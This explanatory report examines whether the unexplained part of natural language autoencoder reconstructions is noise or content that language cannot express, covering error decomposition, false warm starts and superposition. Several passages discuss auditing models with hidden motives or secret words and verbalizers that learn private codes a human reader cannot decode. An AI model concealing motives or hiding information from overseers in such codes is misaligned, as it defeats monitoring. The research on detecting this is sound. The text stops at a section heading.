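# Is the unexplained part of a reconstructed activation noise, or content that language cannot express?

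## Activations, their reconstruction and the part left over

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Several of its methods compress a language model's internal state into a form that people can read, rebuild the state from that form alone, and check how close the copy comes to the original. The copy is never exact. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method of this kind in which the readable form is ordinary English. The English was enough to recover roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the model's states. The remaining 20 to 40 per cent could be noise, in which case losing it doesn't matter. It could also be content that the model uses and that English has no good way to express, in which case anyone who relies on these texts would miss that content without knowing what it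 is. There are other possible explanations too.

### Activations and autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position. An activation depends only on that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final value of the stream into a probability for every possible next token. At earlier layers, an activation holds traces of the text so far, some expectation about what follows, and presumably intermediate results that only later layers use.

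The name "residual stream" can be confusing, because in statistics a residual is the part of the data that a fit misses, whereas the residual stream is the whole vector. This report therefore calls the activation minus its reconstruction the remainder.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into a copy of the input. If the code could be as large as the input, the network would pass the input straight through. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that designers therefore restrict the code to force the network to find a concise description.

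The sparse autoencoder (SAE) restricts the code by charging for its use. In the baseline version that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes, the encoder and decoder for an activation x are

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The squared distance penalises a bad copy. The other term grows with the total size of the code, so most entries of z end up at zero, and each activation comes out as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Nothing in this loss makes a direction meaningful to a human being. People, or other language models, attach labels afterwards by looking at the texts on which a direction is most active. SAEs leave a remainder too, a large enough one that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) called it "dark matter" and studied it for its own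 sake.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related design. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as using three copies of one language model. One copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. Another becomes the verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and the third becomes the reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation without access to the original.

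The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model. It receives a fixed prompt that requests a description of a vector, and the researchers insert the activation into this prompt where a word's embedding would normally go. In the open models, they first scale the activation up to well beyond the size of a typical word embedding. They guess, though they say they have not studied this carefully, that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers mostly unchanged and reaches the depth at which the weights can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, totaling at most a few hundred tokens. Because it samples them at random, the same activation gets a somewhat different text, and therefore a different remainder, each time.

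The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off above the layer that the activation came from. It processes the text inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) converts its state at the last token into the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld point out that activations just after a description of a passage lie in a different region of activation space from activations in the middle of the passage itself, and that the map carries the first region onto the second.

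An untrained copy used as the verbalizer writes nonsense at first, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut snippets of text at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the pair typically explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Claude sees only the snippet and not the activation, however, so its summaries are guesses about what a description should contain. The researchers concede that this introduces unknown biases into the text. The verbalizer presumably starts out with no habitual wording for any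 kind of content that the summaries never mention.

The two halves then train together on activations from a large body of mostly web-like text. For each activation, the verbalizer writes a text and the reconstructor maps that text to a vector. The error is the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error by ordinary regression. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning instead, because its output consists of discrete sampled words and the error gives no gradient through them. A text that leads to a closer reconstruction gets a higher reward, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts like it.

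That reward does not favour readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To keep the text readable, the researchers use both the warm start and a penalty on how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move from those it had after the warm start. This penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty makes the reconstructions somewhat less accurate, so part of the remainder may simply result from requiring readable text.

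Each NLA is trained on a single layer. In the three Claude models in the main study (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), that layer is two-thirds of the way up. Anthropic's researchers also released NLAs for four open models, at similar relative heights. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) lists these as layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, layer 32 of Gemma-3-12B, layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA on layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B and applied it to variants of that model that had a secret word to conceal. For six of the words, the NLA's text named the secret word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an early layer, although it had trained only on layer 24. A fact missing from an NLA's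 text may therefore be in the remainder, or it may be at another layer or token and not in the remainder at all.

### The fraction of variance explained

The standard score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Write h for an activation, t for the text that the verbalizer produces from it, r(t) for the reconstruction, μ for the average activation, and E for an average over many activations and their texts. Then

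FVE = 1 − E‖h − r(t)‖² / E‖h − μ‖²

The numerator is the mean squared error. The denominator is the variance, which is also the mean squared error of always predicting μ. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVE of 0 means it is no better than predicting μ every time.

The researchers rescale every activation to the same length before computing any of this. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that when the reconstruction is also rescaled, the score depends only on the angle θ between the two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos θ). If the length of the raw activation carries information, rescaling removes it before anyone measures a remainder.

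If unit-length activations have a variance of 0.5, a figure assumed only for illustration, an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of that variance unexplained, which is a mean squared error of 0.15. If the reconstruction also has length 1, then 2(1 − cos θ) = 0.15, so cos θ is 0.925 and the angle between the activation and its reconstruction is about 22 degrees. Two activations drawn at random from the same population would have an average cosine of 0.5, which corresponds to 60 degrees. The reconstruction therefore points in much the right direction, but the remainder's typical length is √0.15, or about 39 per cent of the activation's length. The angle depends heavily on the assumed variance. With a variance of 0.2, the same FVE would correspond to an angle of only 14 degrees.

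Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report final values between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models. Opus 4.6 has the lowest curve throughout training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical study on the Alignment Forum, gives its value as 0.61. That study also retrained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on a fifth of the original documents. Other figures come from model cards, the short descriptions that accompany released weights, including *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* by kitft for the official Qwen NLA and *nla gemma3 27b L41 av* for its Gemma counterpart. An independent developer, ceselder, describes a larger run in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*.

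| Target model | FVE before joint training | FVE after joint training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | typically 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B, released NLA | – | 0.763 on training data | *nla gemma3 27b L41 av* |
| Qwen2.5-7B, released NLA | – | 0.752 on training data | kitft |
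| Qwen2.5-7B, a fifth of the documents | – | 0.70 | *How robust are natural language autoencoders* |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 | ceselder |

Small differences between these rows mean little, because the developers used different data and budgets. The choice of baseline also affects the score. According to its card, *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an NLA for a Gemma 4 model, would score about ten percentage points higher with a different baseline.

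How the FVE grows during training is more informative than any single final value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. This cannot continue indefinitely, because the FVE cannot exceed 1, but it means that a reported value depends partly on when training stopped. (The Gemma-3-27B run took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.) ceselder describes the Qwen3.6 run as converging at around 0.78 after 800 steps. That may be a true plateau, but logarithmic growth would look similar at that point, since repeating the gain between steps 400 and 800 would take another 800 steps. Either way, the unexplained 20 to 40 per cent is at best an upper limit on how much of an activation lies beyond language, for those layers and that kind of text, and only as measured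 by squared distance.

### Splitting the error

An NLA can miss part of an activation because the text lacks the information, or because the reconstructor makes poor use of information the text contains. The mean squared error is exactly the sum of the errors from these two causes.

Let m(t) be the average of all the activations that could have given rise to the text t, each weighted by how likely it is to have done so. For someone who knows only t, this average is the best possible guess under squared error. Now insert it between the activation and the reconstruction:

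h − r(t) = [h − m(t)] + [m(t) − r(t)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the two brackets plus a cross term, 2[h − m(t)]·[m(t) − r(t)]. For any fixed text, m(t) − r(t) is a constant vector, while h − m(t) averages to zero by the definition of m(t). The cross term therefore vanishes on average, and what is left is

E‖h − r(t)‖² = E‖h − m(t)‖² + E‖m(t) − r(t)‖²

The mean squared error equals the variance of the activation given the text, plus the error the reconstructor adds by missing the best possible guess from that text. A better reconstructor can reduce only the added error. Reducing the variance requires the verbalizer to write different text.

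The FVE does not determine how much of the error comes from the text and how much from the reconstructor. In the worked example, the error of 0.15 might consist of 0.14 from the text and 0.01 from the reconstructor, or of 0.05 and 0.10. The scoring rule makes a small part of the reconstructor's shortfall unavoidable. An average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, so a reconstruction of length 1 can never equal m(t). If the reconstructor always found the right direction, and m(t) had the same length for every text, an error of 0.15 would split into about 0.144 of variance given the text and 0.006 of shortfall. A large shortfall would have to come from reconstructions that point in the wrong direction.

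In this split, m(t) is the guess of an ideal statistician who knows every pattern in the verbalizer's output, including any private code, meaning wording that helps the reconstructor although its plain meaning is false or irrelevant. A low variance given the text therefore does not imply that the text is true, or that a human reader could learn as much from it. The two quantities are also separate in the algebra but probably not in training, because the verbalizer's reward depends on the current reconstructor. If the reconstructor makes no use of some type of statement, the verbalizer gets no reward for producing it and may well stop, which would turn the reconstructor's shortfall into an omission from the text.

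### Four accounts of the remainder

Noise and unverbalizable content are not the only possibilities. The reconstructor's shortfall is neither, because the information it concerns is already in the text. The variance given the text depends on the text that this particular verbalizer wrote, after this much training and under a length limit and a penalty for changing its style, and another text might have left less variance.

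Unverbalizable content is most usefully defined as information that the model uses and that no readable description of practical length conveys, while unsaid content is information that such a description could convey but that the trained verbalizer leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that some information has a form the model cannot introspect on or express in language. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. But if the trigger is a phrase, anyone who knew it could write it down, so English is adequate and the verbalizer lacks access. The definition requires a readable description because a list of the activation's coordinates, given to enough digits, would convey everything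 without describing it in any ordinary sense.

Bazzani and Mossing approach the same distinction through auditing, where the worry is that the text may omit a useful fact. They suggest that the fact may be absent from the activation, present but unrewarded because it contributes little to the reconstruction, or rewarded but not yet learned. If the model does use the fact, the last two cases are both unsaid content, and neither needs a limit of language to explain it.

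That leaves four accounts of what the remainder contains. The first is that it is noise, meaning variation that carries nothing the model uses later, whether or not it could be put into words. The second is that it is mostly content the text left out but would include with better training, more length or a different reward. The third is that it is continuous geometry, such as exact positions along a scale or a curve, which words can describe only coarsely unless the text becomes too long to be readable. The fourth is that it consists of steps in a computation that come before concepts or fall outside them, so they match no idea a reader has and there is nothing for a word to name.

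The third and fourth accounts are both versions of the claim that language cannot express the content. Under the third, a reader would miss the exact value of a quantity that has a name, while under the fourth they would miss the quantity itself. Since a vector can be a sum of many things, all four accounts can be true of different parts of one remainder. The open question is then how large each part is and how much the model depends on it.

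## What the explained fraction measures

The FVE only compares the reconstructed vector with the original. A text can lead the reconstructor to the right vector without describing what the vector holds, and false statements can do this nearly as well as true ones. So an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that English has captured 70 per cent of the activation, as it would if the reconstruction held what the words convey and the remainder held the rest. All four accounts start from that division.

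### Identifying an activation and describing it

An activation is a fixed function of the model's weights and the text up to that token, so anyone who has both can compute it exactly. Suppose a verbalizer repeated all the preceding text. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the model, so in principle it could run that text through its layers and recover the activation perfectly. The FVE would be 1, but a reader would learn nothing about what the model had done with the text.

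Every activation that arises from English input is therefore determined by some English text, which is another reason the definition of unverbalizable content should require a readable description. The FVE does not distinguish descriptions from other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list verbatim repetition of the input, which they call "input inversion", among the ways their method could fail. The verbalizer cannot repeat the whole context during training, because its text stays under 500 tokens and the activations come from longer contexts, but they find that it sometimes quotes whole sentences. The length limit would not prevent it from quoting all of a short prompt.

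Šekrst and Geld build a general argument on this difference. They call an explanation faithful if the role it gives a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. In their example, one clause of an explanation links the state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and another explains it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The clause about the words identifies the state, and that may be enough for the reconstructor to work from. If so, deleting the clause about bad news does not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false clause, such as one saying that the model is estimating the reader's social class, makes the reconstruction worse only to the extent that the new wording happens to shift the vector.

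An intervention can refute an explanation in a way that reconstruction cannot. Šekrst and Geld recall an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas, and replacing it with one for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the feature had stood for something else, the swap would probably have produced some other answer. But "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would get the same reconstruction score if both led to the same vector, although only the first explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

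It would be wrong to conclude from this that the score ignores roles altogether.

 

Suppose that two states both follow hedging words but differ in whether the model is about to soften bad news. If that difference shows up in the vector and recurs across the training data, the verbalizer earns reward for marking it. The reward leaves open which words do the marking. Denamganaï proves this point in general. Write V for the verbalizer and r for the reconstructor, and let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "rewarded" and "punished" wherever they occur. Relabel everything the verbalizer writes, and let the reconstructor undo the relabelling before it starts:

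(r ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = r ∘ V

Every activation gets the same reconstruction as before, so the reconstruction scores don't change, but a person who takes the words at face value now reads different claims. Even a high FVE therefore can't guarantee that the text is true when read at face value. Denamganaï notes that the proof leaves room for a correlation between FVE and the truth of the text among the NLAs that training actually produces. The two might be correlated because training starts from ordinary English and might stay close to it.

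### A false start with nearly the same score

The study that retrained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B tested how much depends on the warm start by changing the summaries that Claude writes for it. The researchers told Claude to work out which features a model would need to predict the next words, and then to write related nonsense in which every statement was false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The verbalizer and the reconstructor learned from these falsehoods and then trained together as usual.

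The researchers tested both NLAs on 1,000 new snippets. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each output text into claims and scored every claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true of the snippet). The researchers call the true claims "plausible" because nobody knows what is true of the underlying computation.

| Warm start | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
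| Claude's normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Last paragraph of the summaries only | – | 0.67 | – | – |

The false warm start lowered FVE by 0.02, and 99.3 per cent of that NLA's claims were still implausible at the end of training. The normal NLA's claims also became less plausible during joint training, even as its reconstructions improved. The penalty for moving away from the warm start probably helped to preserve the false style. These results come from one small, fairly old model with little training data, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

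Joint training does remove words that don't help the reconstructor. When every warm-start summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the verbalizer's texts within 100 of the 780 training steps. It took up limited space and gave the reconstructor no information, because it was the same for every input. A false claim can still give the reconstructor a good deal of information if it varies with the input.

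The researchers suggest that the score may be high because the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode, or because a few true fragments are enough. There is good evidence for the second explanation. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the snippet correctly, and the NLA learned to do the same. Given a passage about strength training that broke off at "exer", the false-start NLA described a book on exercise book design but quoted "exer" correctly. The NLA that learned only from the last paragraph of each summary, where Claude describes the final token, reached 0.67 after just 540 steps. A grader can also mark a claim as false even if it includes a correct quotation, so 0.7 per cent may understate how much true information the text contains.

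A separate experiment on the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B supports the same conclusion. Nearly all its texts have three paragraphs: one on the kind of document, one that quotes the nearby context, and one on the current token and what may follow it. Removing the first two paragraphs together hurt the reconstruction only a little, while removing the last one hurt it much more. Whole words were easy to reconstruct, and spaces and punctuation marks were hard. That makes sense if the score depends heavily on the current token, because a space can occur almost anywhere and so gives little information about what the model is processing.

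The choice of baseline makes this dependence easy to miss. The FVE measures improvement over the average activation μ. Let μₖ be the average over all places where the current token is k. The total variance then splits into two parts:

E‖h − μ‖² = E‖h − μₖ‖² + E‖μₖ − μ‖²

If a text only named the token, a reconstructor could output μₖ, which (ignoring the rescaling of vectors) would give an FVE equal to the last term divided by the total. Suppose, for illustration, that this share is 40 per cent. An NLA with an FVE of 0.70 would then have explained 0.30 of the remaining 0.60, or half of the variance that the token doesn't explain. The last-paragraph results suggest that the real share is substantial, but they don't measure it, because that paragraph also contains guesses about the continuation.

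Between models, too, a higher FVE does not always mean more accurate text. The Opus 4.6 NLA has an FVE of only 0.61, lower than the Qwen NLA's, but its text is much more accurate. Of its claims, 64 per cent of those about themes are plausible, as are 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. The comparison with Qwen is loose, because the models, texts and graders all differ.

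### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by having a language model change one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell. The score is a cosine similarity, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unedited texts score 0.84, which corresponds very roughly to an FVE of 0.7, because explained variance scales with the square of the cosine.

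Changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 per cent of the 1,517 claims. With a threshold of 0.02 the figure is 4.2 per cent, and with 0.10 it is 1.6 per cent. An alternative editing model often rewrote the words around the claim as well, which inflated the score's apparent dependence on the claims about sevenfold.

Dingeto treats the 2 per cent as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the same detection rate applied to specific claims, the corrected figure would still be below 10 per cent. The reconstruction does depend on the general subject. Masking the content words cut the score from 0.84 to 0.04, while masking the function words lowered it only to 0.72.

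When this NLA's text gets a detail wrong, the correct detail is probably not in the remainder or anywhere else in the activation, or at least not in a form that simple methods can read. Linear probes recovered specific facts from single activations at about 6 per cent above chance, compared with about 18 per cent for the general subject. Some of the facts appear later in the model. Dingeto used the model's own output layer to look for the true values that the text had missed, and found them among its top 50 tokens in 0.6 per cent of cases at the NLA's layer and 10.1 per cent near the end of the network.

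Dingeto also built a setting in which the contents of every activation are known. Small transformers learned to predict stories made from templates, with slots for details such as a name, a place and an object. An NLA then described activations taken partway through each story, when the model had read only some of the slots. In one story Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the NLA put her at a market with a mirror and added that she goes on to paint. The model had not yet reached the activity, so "paint" could not have been a report of it. The description still scored 0.94, and the score fell when Dingeto changed "market", "mirror" or "paint", so the reconstructor was relying on all three false words.

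Such private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto gave the same texts to a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. In the coded slots, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the share for true claims stayed about the same.

In a second set of stories, set in a marketplace, the text also failed to state facts that the activation held. A probe read certain slots correctly in 55 to 72 per cent of cases, while the text stated them correctly in only 15 to 26 per cent. English can express these facts, since each slot takes one ordinary word from a list of at most twenty, so they seem to be content that the text could have stated but didn't. However, if the false word in a slot works as a code for the true one, the reconstructor can still recover the fact. The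 fact is then absent from the text's plain meaning but is not part of the remainder.

### The evidence that the words matter

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by altering the texts. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each reduced the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Dingeto reports a similar result for the Qwen NLA, whose score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after a paraphrase. These results are good evidence against a code that depends on spelling, word order or an odd choice of synonym, but weaker evidence against a code at the level of meaning. If "mirror" stands for a compass, the French word for "mirror" can stand for it too.

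Swapping the reconstructor is a better test for private codes, and Denamganaï did this with two released NLAs. On texts from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the Gemma-3-12B NLA's reconstructor distinguished true accounts of a conversation from false ones about as well as Qwen's own. On texts from the Gemma NLA, Gemma's reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, at least when the true account kept its original wording. Private codes therefore seem to be less of a problem in these NLAs than in Dingeto's small models, though the Gemma NLA shows some sign of them.

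Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims about the input from the Opus 4.6 texts. Removing a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the context raised it more than removing an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that the result supports their view, because a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike, whereas here a false claim helps reconstruction more the closer it is to the subject. They also point out that the test included no claims about what the model was doing.

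Their reading also fits the finding that rewriting the texts to remove contradictions substantially lowered the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this drop because the rewriting deletes information. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so some of the useful information was probably in false claims. Perhaps the verbalizer covers several nearby possibilities when the activation is ambiguous between them. If true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones, training should gradually make the texts more accurate, yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

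Denamganaï measured directly what a reader can learn from the texts. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect and up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. Another language model had to pick the true account using either the transcript or the NLA's text. The wording of the accounts can give the answer away, so Denamganaï used the judge's score with evidence from another conversation as a baseline and reports how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the correct evidence closed. The transcript closed 92 to 100 per cent of the gap, while the NLA text closed about 12 per cent for Qwen and 25 per cent for Gemma.

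The same judge did far better when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. With Qwen's texts, it ranked the right account above a rival 86 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. So the texts identify the conversation well even though they describe it poorly, which is roughly what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. The texts may be only part of the reason the judge did poorly at spotting altered claims, since a linear probe on the activation itself did little better.

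### Recovering the input as a rival explanation

The most direct evidence in favour of the texts is that they become more useful as the FVE rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five evaluations in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, and scores improved during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small. On one classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers add that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks. An NLA could therefore improve on them just by recovering more of the input.

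Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for earlier methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a language model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about activations. They used factual questions, such as which currency a country uses.

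With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64 per cent and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same model also averaged 64 per cent when given only the input text and the question. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and answered the questions from this imperfect copy. This method roughly matched LIT on most tasks when the copy was made from a whole layer of activations. It matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks when the copy was made from a single activation, which is all an NLA receives.

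They also trained target models on biographies of invented people. When the verbalizer had not been trained on the biographies, both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the target model had learned the facts. When only the verbalizer had been trained on them, it still produced the people's attributes when given the target model's activations, so the information must have come from the verbalizer.

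None of these experiments used an NLA, whose reward at least depends on the activation. Dingeto's controls also rule out simple copying as the source of the Qwen score, because the reconstructor scored only 0.27 when given the raw input, compared with 0.84 when given the NLA's text. Part of that gap exists because the reconstructor was trained on descriptions, not raw passages, though Dingeto thinks this explains the smaller part.

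The text sometimes also contains information that is not in the input. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any plausible cue, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They also audited a version of Haiku 3.5 from earlier research that had a hidden motive based on an invented Oxford study. The NLA's texts sometimes named the study when the prompts were quite general.

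Simply recovering the input cannot explain either case. Li and colleagues' other finding is harder to rule out, because the researchers built the auditing NLA from the altered model. The NLA's verbalizer already had the study in its weights, and it might have supplied the name from those weights when the activation held only a much vaguer hint.

### What follows from a given FVE

An FVE sets a minimum on the information in the text. At an FVE of 0.7, the variance that remains given the text is at most 30 per cent of the total, because an imperfect reconstructor can only add to the error. The FVE is also a fair way to compare how well two versions of an NLA reconstruct activations from the same model, layer and data. Measuring how much a person would learn from reading the text requires separate tests, like Denamganaï's.

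The size of the remainder also doesn't show how many of the model's concepts are missing from the text, because concepts differ in how much variance they account for. If 30 per cent of the variance is unexplained, the share of concepts missing could be higher or lower than 30 per cent. A fact that decides the model's answer may account for very little variance, far less than a token's identity.

Listing what the words leave out doesn't show what is in the remainder. An omitted fact may still reach the reconstruction through a code, or may never have been in the activation, and even a correctly stated fact may be in the remainder if the reconstructor doesn't use it. To find out what the remainder contains, researchers have to test the remainder itself, such as by training a probe on h − r(t), or by splicing in the reconstruction and checking which of the model's abilities get worse.

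## The view that the remainder is noise

On this view, an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 could already recover everything that matters, and a higher score would only mean that the text also captured variation that has no effect.

### What noise can mean in a fixed computation

Apart from rounding, the weights and the text completely determine an activation. The model's only randomness comes at the end, when it samples a token. The verbalizer's random sampling also affects the remainder, but that randomness comes from the NLA, not the activation. Noise in an activation can therefore only mean variation that the model doesn't use later, rather than random fluctuation as in a laboratory measurement. Such variation might include rounding error, leftovers of earlier computation, variation too small to change any output, and interference between overlapping features.

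Rounding adds some noise, but far too little to explain the remainder. Models commonly store numbers with about eight binary digits of precision, so one rounding changes a number by at most 0.4 per cent, and the squared error is at most about 0.000015 of the activation's squared length. The remainder in the earlier worked example was 0.15 of the squared length, ten thousand times as much. Unless later layers amplified the errors, a hundred independent roundings would account for only about 1 per cent of it.

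Leftovers of earlier computation are a more serious candidate for noise. A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer subtracts it. For example, one layer might mark a noun as plural and another might use the mark to choose a verb form, after which the mark is no longer needed. Models do remove some of what they write. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major families of open models, on nearly all tokens. An activation recorded between two such layers contains material that the next layer is about to cancel. That material still has an effect, because the next layer presumably has to respond to it in order to cancel it. If a reconstruction left it out, the next layer might still make the correction with nothing to correct. Material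 that is no longer needed at its own token may also be used many tokens later through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

Variation too small to change any output is harder to define, because almost any change to an activation alters the output probabilities slightly. The definition therefore needs a threshold below which a change is ignored. An NLA also drops many small variations at once, and together they may affect the output even if each has a negligible effect alone.

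### Interference between features

Interference is the candidate with the most theory behind it. It follows from superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are active at any moment, a network can give each feature its own direction and store many more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, each active feature adds a small error to the value a later layer reads for a different feature.

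The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose an activation is a sum of unit vectors, f₁ for the feature of interest and f₂ to f₍ₖ₊₁₎ for k other active features, all pointing in random directions. A linear readout of the first feature gives

f₁ · h = 1 + Σ f₁ · fᵢ

where the sum runs over the k other features. The 1 is the signal. Each term in the sum averages zero and has variance 1/d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and a random direction spreads that total evenly over d coordinates. The terms are independent, so the total variance is k/d. With 100 other features in 3,584 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, the variance is 0.028 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. With 1,000 active features it would be 0.53, and a single reading would be worth little. Trained directions are not random, so the true figure could be lower for features that often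 occur together, or higher for features with related meanings.

A standard deviation of 0.17 produces many false readings when thousands of features are inactive. Suppose the model knows 20,000 features and treats any reading above 0.5 as active. An inactive feature would cross that threshold about once in 740 cases, so about 27 features would appear active by mistake, alongside the 100 real ones. If each layer built on such mistakes, they would soon swamp the signal. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) therefore note in the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* that toy models of computation in superposition seem to require error correction, a mechanism that suppresses small spurious readings before they spread.

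The interference in this estimate is in the readout, so the estimate doesn't show that interference makes up the remainder. The activation is exactly the sum of its active features, and a text that named all of them with their strengths would leave no remainder. Interference becomes part of the activation only when a layer acts on a faulty reading and writes the result back. Those faulty writes could add up. If a layer wrote each of the 20,000 features at a spurious strength of 0.05, with independent signs, the squared length of the error would be 20,000 × 0.0025 = 50, against 100 for the real features. A third of the total squared length would then be meaningless, which is about the share that NLAs fail to explain. Nobody has measured the spurious strength, and 0.05 is an assumption chosen to show that the account is arithmetically possible.

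There is some evidence that overlap creates connections with no function. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define interference weights as interactions through the residual stream that connect interpretable components but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They recall that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together. They also say they had no further evidence when they first called these connections interference.

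### Why variance does not measure importance

On the noise view, even 30 per cent of the variance can be dismissed, because a direction's variance doesn't determine how much it affects later layers. Suppose a later layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W. Variation with variance σ² along a unit direction u then changes the product by a mean squared amount of σ²‖Wu‖², whereas the FVE depends only on σ². A direction that holds 20 per cent of the variance has no effect on this layer if ‖Wu‖ is zero. A direction that holds only 0.1 per cent, but for which ‖Wu‖ is 20, has as much effect as one that holds 40 per cent and for which ‖Wu‖ is 1.

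Real layers are not linear, but they are much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that, in experiments on Gemma-2-9B, changes along the most sensitive directions tested affected the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as changes along the least sensitive. So a large remainder may have little effect on the output, though by the same argument a very small one could change it substantially.

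### How later layers treat small changes

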